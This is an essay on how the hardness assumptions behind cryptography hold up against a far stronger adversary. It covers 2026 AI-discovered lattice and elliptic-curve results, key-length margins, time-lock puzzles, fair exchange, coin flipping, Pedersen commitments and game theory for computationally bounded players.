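A large quantum computer could efficiently factor numbers and solve elliptic-curve problems, so NIST chose new public-key standards. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on structured lattices. They hide a secret in a long list of linear equations with small random errors added to the answers. Without the errors, anyone could recover the secret with school algebra.

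Every coefficient in an unstructured scheme's equations is random, whereas each row within a block of a structured scheme repeats the previous row, shifted by one place and with a sign changed. A single row of 256 numbers can therefore define a block of 65,536, which makes keys much smaller but also gives an attacker a pattern to try to exploit.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers produced with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems that is, in theory, faster than any earlier method. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the other three strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices. Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. Several of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG),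 a new panel of 21 specialists from universities and industry, which published its assessment on the same day as the papers.

The gain is entirely mathematical. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time for a fixed number of blocks is n to a power proportional to log n, where n is the block size. This running time is called quasi-polynomial, which means it eventually exceeds every polynomial but grows far more slowly than an exponential. If the power were exactly log₂ n, the attack would take 2¹²⁸ steps at a block size of about 2,500 and 2²⁵⁶ steps at a block size of 65,536, which is about 26 times larger. If the attack took exponential time, doubling the block size would be enough to raise the number of steps from 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶.

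The new attack is useless at real key sizes. If it took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, a block size n of 256 would mean only 2⁶⁴ steps, while designers meant the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit AES key. But CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The difference comes entirely from constants and other factors that the simple formula leaves out. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks rather than by increasing n, the case in which the new attack does best.

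Anthropic said the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". It still counted ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

Aaronson wrote, a few hours before the papers came out, that if the result was correct, nobody could go on treating the structured problems as hard for quantum computers, and some "post-quantum" cryptography was not really post-quantum. He saw no imminent danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer and has enormous constants, and the systems that use these lattices apparently don't rely on them alone. But he added that constants "very often are improved". When NIST settled on structured lattices in 2022, he had asked people why they didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a problem with less structure, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

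CIRG also expects improvements soon, but leaves open whether they will make the real standards easier to break. It still recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the systems they replace. It also advises users to pick the highest security level they can and to combine schemes that use different mathematics. NIST has already chosen a backup, HQC, that does not use lattices.

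The three readings rest on the same facts but differ over what counts as the failure of an assumption. By the textbook definition, the assumption still holds, because a quasi-polynomial algorithm does not run in polynomial time. Aaronson compares it with the exponential difficulty that people had expected, and by that standard it has failed. A weaker agent that only has to keep a move secret for a few hours can rely on the estimate of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. An agent whose secrets must last thirty years has more reason to share Aaronson's worry, since nobody knows how far the constants will fall.

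The work on unstructured lattices adds a kind of evidence the debate had lacked, because a strong AI system, and not only human mathematicians, has now looked for an attack and failed to find one. Anthropic reported no improvement in ordinary attacks on any mainstream lattice system, and none in quantum attacks on the unstructured ones. CIRG considers this result and the three supporting papers meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure.

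An AI's failure to find a flaw in a scheme is stronger evidence that the scheme is secure if the AI tried harder. Suppose a scheme has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw. If the AI would find an existing flaw 60 per cent of the time, its failure lowers that chance to about 4 per cent. If it would find one only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent. CIRG has therefore asked the laboratories to publish which schemes they attacked, which ones resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

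### The findings that the laboratories withheld

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed further discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In a separate statement that day, the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It did not name the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

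The NSA's notice described a "significant threat", which Reuters could not immediately reconcile with the milder joint statement, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and a flaw that takes years to exploit could expose a military secret without endangering next week's bank payments. In the wording quoted in Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, the NSA also attributes the threat to the new discoveries together with existing concerns about quantum computing, which is a much weaker claim than the article's headline.

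In its accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods that it had never approved for their networks, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not describe any of them as broken, and it suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was blunter, writing that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal". Cloudflare was one of eight companies that had called for faster migration that day. Prince told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

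Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies added that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, have nothing to do with the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and promised safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

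On 7 December, The New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the weakness involves elliptic curves (described in Stone, 2026, *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*). One source said that only a weaker version seemed exposed, and the newspaper could not determine how severe the flaw was. The Ethereum Foundation has called one curve, BN254, insecure, but no laboratory or agency has said that the curve Bitcoin uses is affected. Until someone publishes the mathematics, outsiders can't tell whether this is a small speed-up that longer keys would offset or a break that longer keys wouldn't fix.

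### When only one side knows which assumptions fail

For at least some weeks in 2026, two companies knew that certain widely used cryptography was weaker than everyone else believed. The Rupture Brief describes such knowledge as becoming "the private holding" of two laboratories and the officials they consult. The weaker AI would be in the same position as the people who didn't know, except that in 2026 the stronger side chose to warn them.

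Outsiders had to judge the flaws by how better-informed parties behaved. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with the critical systems. Few companies would take on that expense for flaws of only theoretical interest, so the new date is probably better evidence of how serious the flaws are than the wording of the statements, but it doesn't show which systems are in danger. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3 per cent after the statement of 5 December and lost the gain the same afternoon.

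The companies could reveal this much because they wanted everyone to migrate. An opponent that meant to exploit such a flaw would want others to stay on the weak scheme. It would keep using the scheme for its own unimportant messages and quietly move the important ones to another, so the weaker agent would see nothing unusual. Two laboratories found flaws separately within a few months, so a third party may well have found them too. The joint statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones.

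Goldwasser gave the best-known reply to these attacks on 4 December. She concluded that, on the available evidence, the mathematical foundations of digital security were not beginning to crumble. She thinks confidence should depend on whether systems withstand rigorous scrutiny and change in response to what it finds, and should never have depended on the absence of attacks. AI gives researchers a powerful new tool for that scrutiny, and may also help them discover fundamental limits on what breaking a cryptosystem requires. She wants laboratories to be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten deployed systems, but she opposes slowing the research, since no one can confine mathematics to one country or a few companies. Designers should choose key sizes that leave room for the improvements AI will bring.

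Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. Practical schemes for this usually rely on structured lattices. Her argument fits the lattice papers well, because anyone can check the attack, try to improve it and choose larger keys in response. It fits the withheld findings less well because, although the scrutiny has taken place, the cryptographers who would normally learn from it know only that they should move to something else.

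### Which assumptions the findings touch

The table groups the published results by the problem that has to be hard, and lists what a weaker agent could use each problem for. It leaves out the withheld findings because nobody outside a small group can confidently classify them.

| Problem that must be hard | Published change in 2026 | What a weaker agent could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | Record up from 829 to 896 bits; two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA | Blum's coin flip; secret messages between strangers |
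| Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | Slightly subexponential algorithm | Secret messages between strangers; signatures |
| Structured lattices | Quasi-polynomial quantum attack and slightly subexponential ordinary one, both impractical | The same, with protection against quantum computers |
| Unstructured lattices | Stronger theoretical support | The same, with larger keys |
| Block ciphers and hash functions | No change from any of these results | Unpredictable moves; commitments; messages under a shared key |

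All the damage is in the top three rows, where the problems have the most mathematical structure. This is roughly what Pimpale and Cook predicted when they distinguished structured problems from unstructured ones. The lattice papers are the clearest evidence, since the same research programme weakened the structured version of a problem and strengthened the case for the unstructured one. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) similarly argues that AI is very good at spotting patterns and that hash functions have fewer of them than lattices do. He runs StarkWare, a company built on hash-based proofs, so he too stands to gain from this conclusion.

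None of the published results in the table weakens the block ciphers, hash functions or generators that a weaker agent would normally use to choose its moves. The 3-SAT algorithm comes closest, since it weakens some simpler functions that theorists have proposed as generators, but it has no practical effect on AES or SHA-256.

The withheld findings could still have changed this, but Anthropic and OpenAI say they leave NIST's post-quantum standards untouched. Those standards include a signature scheme, SLH-DSA, that depends only on hash functions. It stretches a short secret seed into a huge number of secret values, and each signature reveals a few of them. Anyone who could predict the unrevealed values from the revealed ones could forge signatures. Predicting those values is the same task as predicting an agent's next move from its earlier ones. If the laboratories are right, then, the findings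 don't include a practical way to predict generators built this way from the standard hash functions.

The evidence for AES is less direct, because NIST's post-quantum standards don't depend on it. In March, Stern (2026) presented the NSA's list of approved algorithms for quantum-resistant systems, which includes AES-256 alongside ML-KEM and the hash functions SHA-384 and SHA-512. Stern expected no major revisions, but that was months before the discoveries. The December advice to move to the new public-key standards is slightly better evidence, because the move leaves AES in place and so wouldn't fix a flaw in it.

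The published results also depend on which systems people chose to attack. Factoring and lattices were obvious targets, because factoring has a public series of challenge numbers of increasing size and lattices were about to protect much of the internet. The laboratories have not said how hard they tried to break AES. If they spent little effort on it, the lack of a published break is little evidence of its strength, but if they attacked it as hard as they attacked lattices and failed, that would be some of the year's best news for the weaker agent.

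## How large an advantage in computing power the guarantees tolerate

Suppose AES and the standard hash functions have no flaw for a better mathematician to find. The stronger agent must then rely on computing power. The definitions given so far do not determine how much it would need, because they require every efficient attack to fail once the security parameter is large enough, without specifying how large that is. Damgård and Nielsen (2008) warn in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* that a problem can be hard by this standard and still be easy at the sizes people use.

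### Counting steps

Cryptographers close this gap by using exact numbers, an approach called concrete security. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attack that runs for at most t steps has an advantage greater than ε. The earlier limit of 2⁻⁴⁰ per round on a predictor's advantage in matching pennies is an example of ε, and it must be stated together with a value of t, such as 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Some reductions carry these numbers over unchanged. In an example from *Commitment Schemes* (2008), lecture slides from the University of Tartu, a sender commits to a value by encrypting it and deleting the decryption key. If the encryption is (t, ε)-secure, the commitment is (t, ε)-hiding. Other reductions weaken the guarantee, as Yao's next-bit theorem does by a factor of the string's length. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) compares four definitions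 of secure encryption that are equivalent if one ignores polynomial factors, and shows that some are stronger than others when those factors are counted.

### Trying every key

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Trying them all would take about 9 billion years with all the computing resources Bitcoin miners had in 2026, according to *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine*. A machine that made 10³⁰ trials a year, about 26 times as many as the miners, would need 340 million years. A machine a million times faster than that would need 340 years, and one a billion times faster would need about four months.

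A large enough advantage can therefore break a 128-bit key. But each extra bit doubles the work, and 2²⁰ is about a million, so 20 more bits cancel a millionfold advantage and 30 more cancel a billionfold one. The machine that needed four months to break a 128-bit key would need about 10³⁸ years to break a 256-bit one. To use the longer key, the weaker agent needs 128 more random bits and about 40 per cent more computation, because AES-256 scrambles each block 14 times and AES-128 only 10.

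This calculation depends on the total number of keys the opponent can try, not on the ratio between the two agents' computing power. A phone chip with a 256-bit key therefore has the same protection as a data centre with a 256-bit key.

Physics also limits searches of this size. A principle proposed by Rolf Landauer in 1961 sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and this minimum falls with temperature. Erasing one bit for each of 2²⁵⁶ trials, at the temperature of outer space, would take more energy than the Sun gives off in 10²⁰ years. A computer that erased nothing could in theory avoid this energy requirement, but nobody knows how to build one on anything like that scale.

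Lov Grover's search algorithm lets a quantum computer find one key among N in about 0.79 × √N trials, or a little under 2⁶⁴ for a 128-bit key. This does not halve the effective length of every key, although many people have concluded that it does. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that the trials have to run one after another, which would take a single machine hundreds of thousands of years, and that dividing them among machines loses much of the speedup. An ordinary search split between 65,536 computers finishes 65,536 times sooner, but Grover's search finishes only 256 times sooner. If each quantum computer performed a million operations a second without error for ten years, as Valsorda assumes, breaking one AES-128 key in that time would take about 140 trillion of them.

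That number falls with the square of each machine's speed, so if the machines were a million times faster, about 140 of them would be enough. A 256-bit key would raise the number again by a factor of at least 2¹²⁸. Valsorda calls 256-bit security levels "somewhere between a comfort blanket and numerology", because nobody expects an attacker to count even to 2¹²⁸. He also argues that replacing 128-bit keys everywhere would distract engineers from more urgent work. An agent choosing a key for the first time, against an opponent whose hardware it cannot estimate, has less reason to settle for a shorter key.

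Valsorda allows for some cases where 128 bits are too few. One is when an opponent needs to break only one of many keys. If a million copies of the weaker agent each encrypt the same known message under their own 128-bit keys, the opponent can compare each trial with all million results, and should find some copy's key after about 2¹⁰⁸ trials. Hash outputs also need to be longer than keys. To cheat on a hash commitment, a sender needs only to find two openings with the same hash, which takes roughly as many attempts as the square root of the number of possible outputs. For a 128-bit hash that is about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which the machine that makes 10³⁰ trials a year would finish in under a millisecond. A 256-bit hash raises the number to about 2¹²⁸.

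These calculations all assume that the opponent has no better method than search. New algorithms of the kind AI systems found in 2026 could change the results.

### A margin the opponent can buy

Merkle's puzzles, which let strangers agree on a secret in public, protect against a much smaller advantage in computing power than a long key does. *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008) describes his original version from 1974. It uses a public function that behaves like a table of random outputs and accepts n² different inputs. The two agents each pick 10n inputs at random and publish the outputs. This gives 100n² pairs, each with a 1 in n² chance of matching, so they can expect about 100 matches. They choose a matching output and use the input behind it as their key. An eavesdropper sees the matching output but not the input, and has to try about half of the n²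 possibilities to find it.

If n is a billion and each agent can evaluate the function a billion times a second, the exchange takes them ten seconds. An eavesdropper of the same speed needs about 16 years to find the key, which may be long enough, but one a billion times faster needs only half a second.

The agents could restore some of the margin by raising n to a trillion. Their exchange would then take nearly three hours and keep the secret for about six days. If each output were 20 bytes long, each agent would also have to send 200 terabytes. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) cites this heavy communication as a reason Merkle's puzzles are probably impractical even against ordinary opponents.

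Barak and Mahmoody proved that if two parties use only a random function to agree on a key, and each evaluates it n times, an eavesdropper can find the key with a number of evaluations proportional to n². The parties can share something the eavesdropper lacks only if both have evaluated the function on the same input. The eavesdropper looks for those inputs by working out which inputs each party is likely to have used, given the messages so far. Cryptographers had long hoped that a better protocol would widen the gap. The best attack that Impagliazzo and Rudich could find in 1989 took about n⁶ evaluations, which left room for a protocol that takes 10⁹ operations to run and 10⁵⁴ to break. An attacker with a billionfold advantage would still have needed the equivalent of 10⁴⁵ operations to break it.

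Merkle argued that such margins improve as technology does. If everyone's computers become ten times faster, honest users can make n ten times larger, and the eavesdropper then has a hundred times as much work and needs ten times as long. But if only the stronger agent's computers get faster, the margin shrinks in proportion. A quantum eavesdropper using Grover's algorithm needs only about n steps, which removes the margin altogether. Gilles Brassard and colleagues later found a protocol that keeps a margin of nearly n¹·⁵ against quantum computers.

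Two weaker agents that have never met must choose between public-key schemes such as RSA, which rely on structured problems that could suddenly become easy to solve, and an unstructured method that an opponent with enough computing power can break.

### Locks that open after a delay

Some protocols are designed to let the opponent succeed, but only after a certain time. *Time Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings* (2022) points out that a polynomial limit on the opponent is too vague for these protocols. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced time-lock puzzles in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996) to "send information into the future", for instance a sealed bid that nobody can read until an auction closes.

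In their puzzle, the solver starts with a number a and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by N, the product of two secret primes, each time. The final number unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers finish no sooner than one. The puzzle's creator, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut. For example, with N = 21 = 3 × 7 and a = 2, five squarings give 4, 16, 4, 16 and 4. The creator instead multiplies 3 − 1 by 7 − 1 to get 12, divides 2⁵ by 12 to get the remainder 8, and computes 2⁸ = 256, which also leaves remainder 4 when divided by 21. The shortcut is quick even when t is in the trillions.

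A single faster computer does help, however. Rivest and colleagues accepted this because they believed consumer hardware was nearly as fast as anything intelligence agencies had. If the stronger agent can square numbers a million times faster than the puzzle's creator expected, a ten-year puzzle lasts about five minutes. If it can factor N, it can use the creator's shortcut.

Ronald Rivest tested the idea in public with a puzzle published in 1999 and meant to last 35 years. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he congratulated the people who had solved it by 2019. Bernard Fabrot finished first, after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor. A team led by Simon Peffers finished soon afterwards but needed only about two months, using a chip configured for the task. The better hardware let them run a single chain of calculations about twenty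 times as fast.

Large AI systems get most of their computing power from running many chips in parallel. An agent with a million times the weaker agent's total power may therefore be only a few dozen times faster at a calculation whose steps must run in sequence. Time-lock puzzles rely on such calculations, so they tolerate this kind of advantage fairly well.

Boneh and Naor's *Timed Commitments* builds the same kind of delay into commitments. If the sender refuses to open one, the receiver can force it open with 2ᵏ squarings, where k is typically between 30 and 50. The sender proves at the start, without revealing the value, that forcing will work. With k = 40 and a million squarings a second, forcing takes about 13 days. Adding a thousand processors of the same speed would hardly shorten this, but a single processor a million times faster would need about one second.

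### Exchanging secrets bit by bit

Two agents that want to swap secrets have a similar problem, because whoever receives the other's secret first can leave without sending their own. Pinkas's *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation* gives the example of a sale. The buyer enters an offer and the seller a reserve price, and a protocol computes the price without revealing either number directly. If the seller learns the result first and sees that the offer exceeded the reserve, they can stop the protocol, claim the connection failed, and return with a reserve price equal to the buyer's offer.

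Two parties can exchange secrets one bit at a time, with a proof that each bit is genuine. Damgård (1995), in *Practical and Provably Secure Release of a Secret and Exchange of Signatures*, explains that neither party is then ever more than one bit ahead. If party A stops and could find the rest of B's secret in time T, B could find the rest of A's in at most 2T. Damgård adds that a party with much more powerful hardware will need much less actual time.

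Suppose each agent's secret is locked with an 80-bit key. The weaker agent can try 2⁴⁰ keys a day, and the stronger agent, which is about a million times faster, can try 2⁶⁰. They take turns revealing bits of their keys. After each has revealed 20 bits, 60 bits of each key are still unknown. The stronger agent can stop there and find the rest of the other's key within a day, while the weaker agent would need about 2,900 years. The weaker agent can finish within a day only once 40 bits or fewer are unknown, so a millionfold advantage lets the stronger agent stop 20 bits earlier than the weaker agent could.

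Longer keys don't help here. With 256-bit keys, the stronger agent waits until only 60 bits are missing. A gradual exchange has to pass through every level of difficulty from impossible to trivial, so at some point the task is feasible only for the stronger agent.

If both agents knew the ratio was a million, they could make the exchange fair by having the stronger agent stay 20 bits ahead in revealing its key. But the stronger agent has an incentive to understate its speed. Pinkas instead replaces the ordinary key search with a timed series of squarings that nobody can usefully divide between machines, and each message halves the number left. A faster single processor still gives an advantage. The agents can also avoid the timing problem by naming a judge they both trust, who acts only if one of them breaks off the exchange.

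### Coin flips that one side can abandon

When two people flip a coin by telephone, one of them can cheat even if they have equal computing power. Suppose Alice commits to a random bit, Bob announces another, and the coin is heads if the two bits match. Alice knows the result before she opens her commitment, so if she has lost, she can hang up and pretend that the line failed. If Bob then tosses his own coin to settle the result, Alice wins three times in four.

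Longer protocols reduce this advantage but can't remove it. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) considers the result that each party would announce if the other quit at a given moment. Before the parties exchange any messages, these two fallback results are independent, so if each is a fair coin flip, they agree half the time. By the end of an honest run they should always agree, so at some point in the r rounds the agreement must grow by an amount of order 1/r. A party that computes its own fallback result at that point, and quits or continues depending on that result, can bias the other party's result by a similar amount. If honest parties always agree, the bias is at least 1/(8r + 2). With 100 rounds, one party can raise the probability of one side of the coin to at least 50.12 per cent.

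That bias is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only as 1/r, where r is the number of rounds. A cheater only has to run the honest program and choose when to stop, so the weaker agent can cheat the stronger one just as easily. Cryptographers have since built protocols whose bias is also of order 1/r, so Cleve's lower bound can't be raised much.

The divorcing couple can solve the problem by agreeing that whoever hangs up loses. Alice can still force a result, but only the one she doesn't want. The rule is harder to use when lines often fail by accident, or when neither party knows which result the other prefers.

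### Choosing which agent the assumption restrains

Time-lock puzzles and gradual exchanges depend on a limit to the opponent's speed, so they fail against a fast enough opponent. Commitments let the weaker agent avoid relying on such a limit. No ordinary two-party commitment is both statistically hiding and statistically binding, but the weaker agent can choose a statistically hiding scheme, in which the only unproved assumption is about its own ability to break the binding.

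A statistically hiding scheme does this when the weaker agent is the sender. *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) gives an efficient one. The parties fix a large prime p, a prime q that divides p − 1, and two numbers g and h. The powers of g and the powers of h leave the same q remainders when divided by p. To commit to a number s, the sender picks a random t between 0 and q − 1 and sends the remainder of gˢhᵗ when divided by p. To open the commitment, the sender reveals s and t.

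With p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and h = 3, the sender might commit to 5 by picking t = 4 and computing 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592, which leaves remainder 16 when divided by 23. But 2⁷ × 3¹ = 384 also leaves remainder 16, so the sender might equally have committed to 7 with t = 1. Each number from 0 to 10 has exactly one t that gives 16. Since the sender picks every t with the same probability, even a receiver with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the number from the 16.

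A sender who wants to switch from 5 to 7 has to find that second opening. With both openings, the sender knows that 2⁵ × 3⁴ and 2⁷ × 3¹ leave the same remainder, so 3³ and 2² do too. Raising both to the fourth power shows that 3¹² and 2⁸ also leave the same remainder. Since 3¹¹ leaves remainder 1, 3¹² leaves remainder 3, and so does 2⁸. The sender has found the power of g that gives h, which is a discrete logarithm. This is easy with p = 23, but the scheme's security rests on the assumption that it is infeasible when p has thousands of bits.

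The sender must not choose h, because a sender who picked h as a known power of g could open the commitment to any number. The receiver can safely choose it, since knowing that power doesn't help anyone read the commitment. But the sender should check that h isn't 1 and that h^q leaves remainder 1. If a dishonest receiver supplied h = 1 in the example, a commitment to 5 would always be 9, the remainder of 2⁵ = 32, and the receiver could recover the 5 by looking up which power of 2 gives 9.

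With this scheme, a later breakthrough can't expose the number the weaker agent committed to, even if the stronger agent has kept the commitment for thirty years. The assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute is needed only to stop the weaker agent from changing its number before it opens the commitment, so the stronger agent is the one that has to believe it. If someone published a fast method for computing discrete logarithms, the weaker agent's commitments would no longer convince anyone, but the numbers already in them would stay hidden.

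When the stronger agent is the sender, the weaker one should ask for a statistically binding commitment, such as Naor's. The stronger agent's secret then has only computational protection, but the weaker agent is the one trying to read it. Whichever agent is the sender, the scheme relies on limits to what the weaker agent can compute, and assuming such limits is much safer than assuming any for the stronger agent.

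The same choice works for coin flips. If the weaker agent commits to its bit with Pedersen's scheme and the stronger agent then announces a bit, the stronger agent has to choose without any information about the result. The weaker agent also learns the result first, so only it can quit after seeing the result.

Pseudorandom moves and messages encrypted under a short key offer no such choice. They have to be secure against the stronger agent itself, so their security always depends on an assumption about what that agent can compute.

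### What is impossible without assumptions

An agent that makes no hardness assumption can't use ordinary commitments, because, as Damgård and Nielsen note, any two-party commitment scheme implies that one-way functions exist. It also can't safely stretch a short seed into a longer pseudorandom string, or agree on a secret with a stranger over a line that the stronger agent hears in full. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every private choice the two might have made and keep those that fit the messages.

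These impossibility results assume only two parties, each of whom receives exactly what the other sends. Damgård and Nielsen point out that a commitment can be both statistically hiding and statistically binding over a noisy line, because the sender then doesn't know exactly what the receiver got. Quantum communication lets two parties agree on a secret key that no amount of computing power can reveal, but it doesn't by itself make unconditional commitments possible.

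Extra parties can also make up for the missing assumption. To commit to a bit, the weaker agent can toss a coin, tell one trustee the result, and tell a second trustee whether the bit matches it. Neither trustee alone learns anything about the bit, and the agent can't change it later if both keep honest records. The stronger agent can read the bit only by getting both trustees' records, which doesn't require computing power.

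## What game theory proves about players with limited computing power

Unpredictability helps an agent only if it raises the highest average payoff the agent can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. In matching pennies, an agent can guarantee an average of zero by tossing coins, and no strategy guarantees more. In other games, the outcome depends on a secret that an opponent with enough computing power could work out. Classical game theory assumes that players have unlimited computing power, so under that assumption the opponent wins those games.

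### Publishing a puzzle

*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) gives a simple example. Both players know a one-way permutation f. The weaker agent picks an n-bit string x and publishes f(x). The stronger agent then names a string z. The stronger agent wins a point from the weaker agent if z = x and loses a point otherwise.

In classical game theory, the stronger agent wins in every Nash equilibrium, because only one x gives the published value and naming that x counts as a strategy even if nobody can carry it out. If both players must use efficient programs, the weaker agent wins almost every time by picking x at random, because an efficient opponent then has only a negligible probability of finding it.

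Efficient players still have no exact Nash equilibrium here, because the stronger agent can always do very slightly better by testing one more candidate for x. To get around this, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, defined a computational Nash equilibrium as a pair of efficient strategies from which neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another efficient strategy. In the example, the players are in such an equilibrium when the weaker agent picks a random x and the stronger one names a random z. The stronger agent nearly always loses, but no other efficient program would do noticeably better.

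Both players must be efficient, but they don't have to be equally fast. The definition excludes only an opponent that can invert f, whether by trying every input or by using an algorithm nobody else knows. The weaker agent's victory therefore depends on the same hardness assumption as the cryptography.

### Players with different speeds

Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, object that an external time limit doesn't explain why a player would stop computing when time runs out. Their version replaces the limit with a discount on time. Alice sends Bob a number, and Bob tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser 1, but each player's prize shrinks by a fixed fraction with every step that player computes.

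A faster computer makes its owner more patient in this sense. Suppose each prize loses half its value with every second of computing. If Alice's machine performs a million operations a second and Bob's performs a trillion, Alice loses roughly a millionth of her prize per operation and Bob loses roughly a trillionth of his. Call these fractions ε and δ, and let c be the exponent for which δ = εᶜ. Here c is 2, because a trillion is a million squared.

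Fortnow and Santhanam proved that if factoring a typical n-bit number takes more than about nᶜ steps, there is an equilibrium in which Alice gets close to 2. They also proved that if it takes noticeably fewer, Bob wins in every equilibrium. In the first case, Alice sends a random number as long as she can write down before her prize shrinks much, about 50,000 bits at these speeds. Bob gives up at once and takes his 1. To do noticeably better, he would have to factor a substantial fraction of Alice's numbers before his own prize shrank too much, which would take a faster algorithm than the theorem's assumption allows.

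If factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm for typical inputs, Alice can win for every value of c. Bob's speed can then be any fixed power of hers, a far larger gap than a constant factor of a million or a billion. But the theorem describes what happens in the limit as both computers get faster, so Alice still has to count the steps needed to factor a particular number to know whether it is safe from a particular machine.

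Even when factoring is hard, the game has another equilibrium in which Bob wins because Alice sends the number 2. Alice can avoid it because she moves first. Under a stricter definition of equilibrium, Bob can use a different program for each pair of speeds. He then always wins, because his program can contain a table of the numbers Alice might send and their factors. For 50,000-bit numbers, the table could have up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries. The model counts the steps Bob's program runs but not the work of building the table, so this result doesn't mean that a real Alice would lose.

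### How many random bits matching pennies needs

In repeated matching pennies, hardness lets players use fewer random bits, rather than protecting a secret as it does in the factoring game. Budinich and Fortnow showed that when players have unlimited computing power, the n-round game has a γ-equilibrium if and only if both players have at least (1 − γ)n random bits. In a γ-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than γ pennies per round by changing strategy.

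To prove that the bits are necessary, they analyse the opponent that lists every sequence of moves still possible and bets with the majority. They keep a score for this opponent, which is its winnings so far minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of sequences left. The score rises by at least 1 per round on average:

| Share of the list that agrees on the next move | Expected winnings in the round | Expected fall in the logarithm | Expected rise in the score |
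|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three quarters | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With (1 − γ)n random bits to discover, the score starts at −(1 − γ)n, so after n rounds it averages at least γn. The logarithm is never negative, so the average winnings must also be at least γn. If both players were short of random bits, each could win this much by listing sequences. One player's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both be winning already, and at least one would want to switch to listing sequences.

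In the other direction, players with (1 − γ)n bits can use them up in the opening rounds. After that, one player always shows heads while the other alternates between heads and tails. Either could win all the remaining rounds by changing its play, but those rounds are only a fraction γ of the game.

Efficient players probably can't run the listing strategy, because counting the remaining sequences is a very hard problem in general. Budinich and Fortnow proved that efficient players need only n^δ random bits each in a game of n rounds, for any δ above zero, if and only if one-way functions exist. The most either player can then gain per round is smaller than any chosen inverse power of n once n is large. With δ = ½, a million-round game would take about a thousand bits per player instead of a million.

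If one-way functions exist, both players can use a pseudorandom generator to stretch short random seeds into long sequences of moves, and neither can gain by changing strategy without predicting the generator's output. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can predict any sequence generated from a short seed. Whichever player isn't already winning would do better by using such an algorithm, so no equilibrium with short seeds exists.

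The negative half of this theorem also holds for the wider class of zero-sum games that Hubáček and colleagues studied, except those in which one move is always at least as good as the others. However, their proof guarantees the predictor a gain only in the one round where it first acts on what it has learned. Over a million rounds, that gain could average less than a millionth of a penny per round. They leave open whether an efficient opponent could win a constant amount per round if one-way functions don't exist.

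In all these theorems, hardness substitutes for scarce random bits, so an agent with one private random bit per round doesn't need hardness. A million rounds take only 125 kilobytes. The agent needs hardness if it has no private source of fresh bits, or if it has to coordinate many moves with an ally who shares only a short seed.

### Games where predictability does little harm

Some games need hardly any randomness because the players can both gain by cooperating. Hubáček and colleagues add two moves to matching pennies, "cooperate" and "punish". If both players cooperate, each earns 3. A player who shows heads or tails while the other cooperates earns 6. A player whose opponent punishes earns at most −3.

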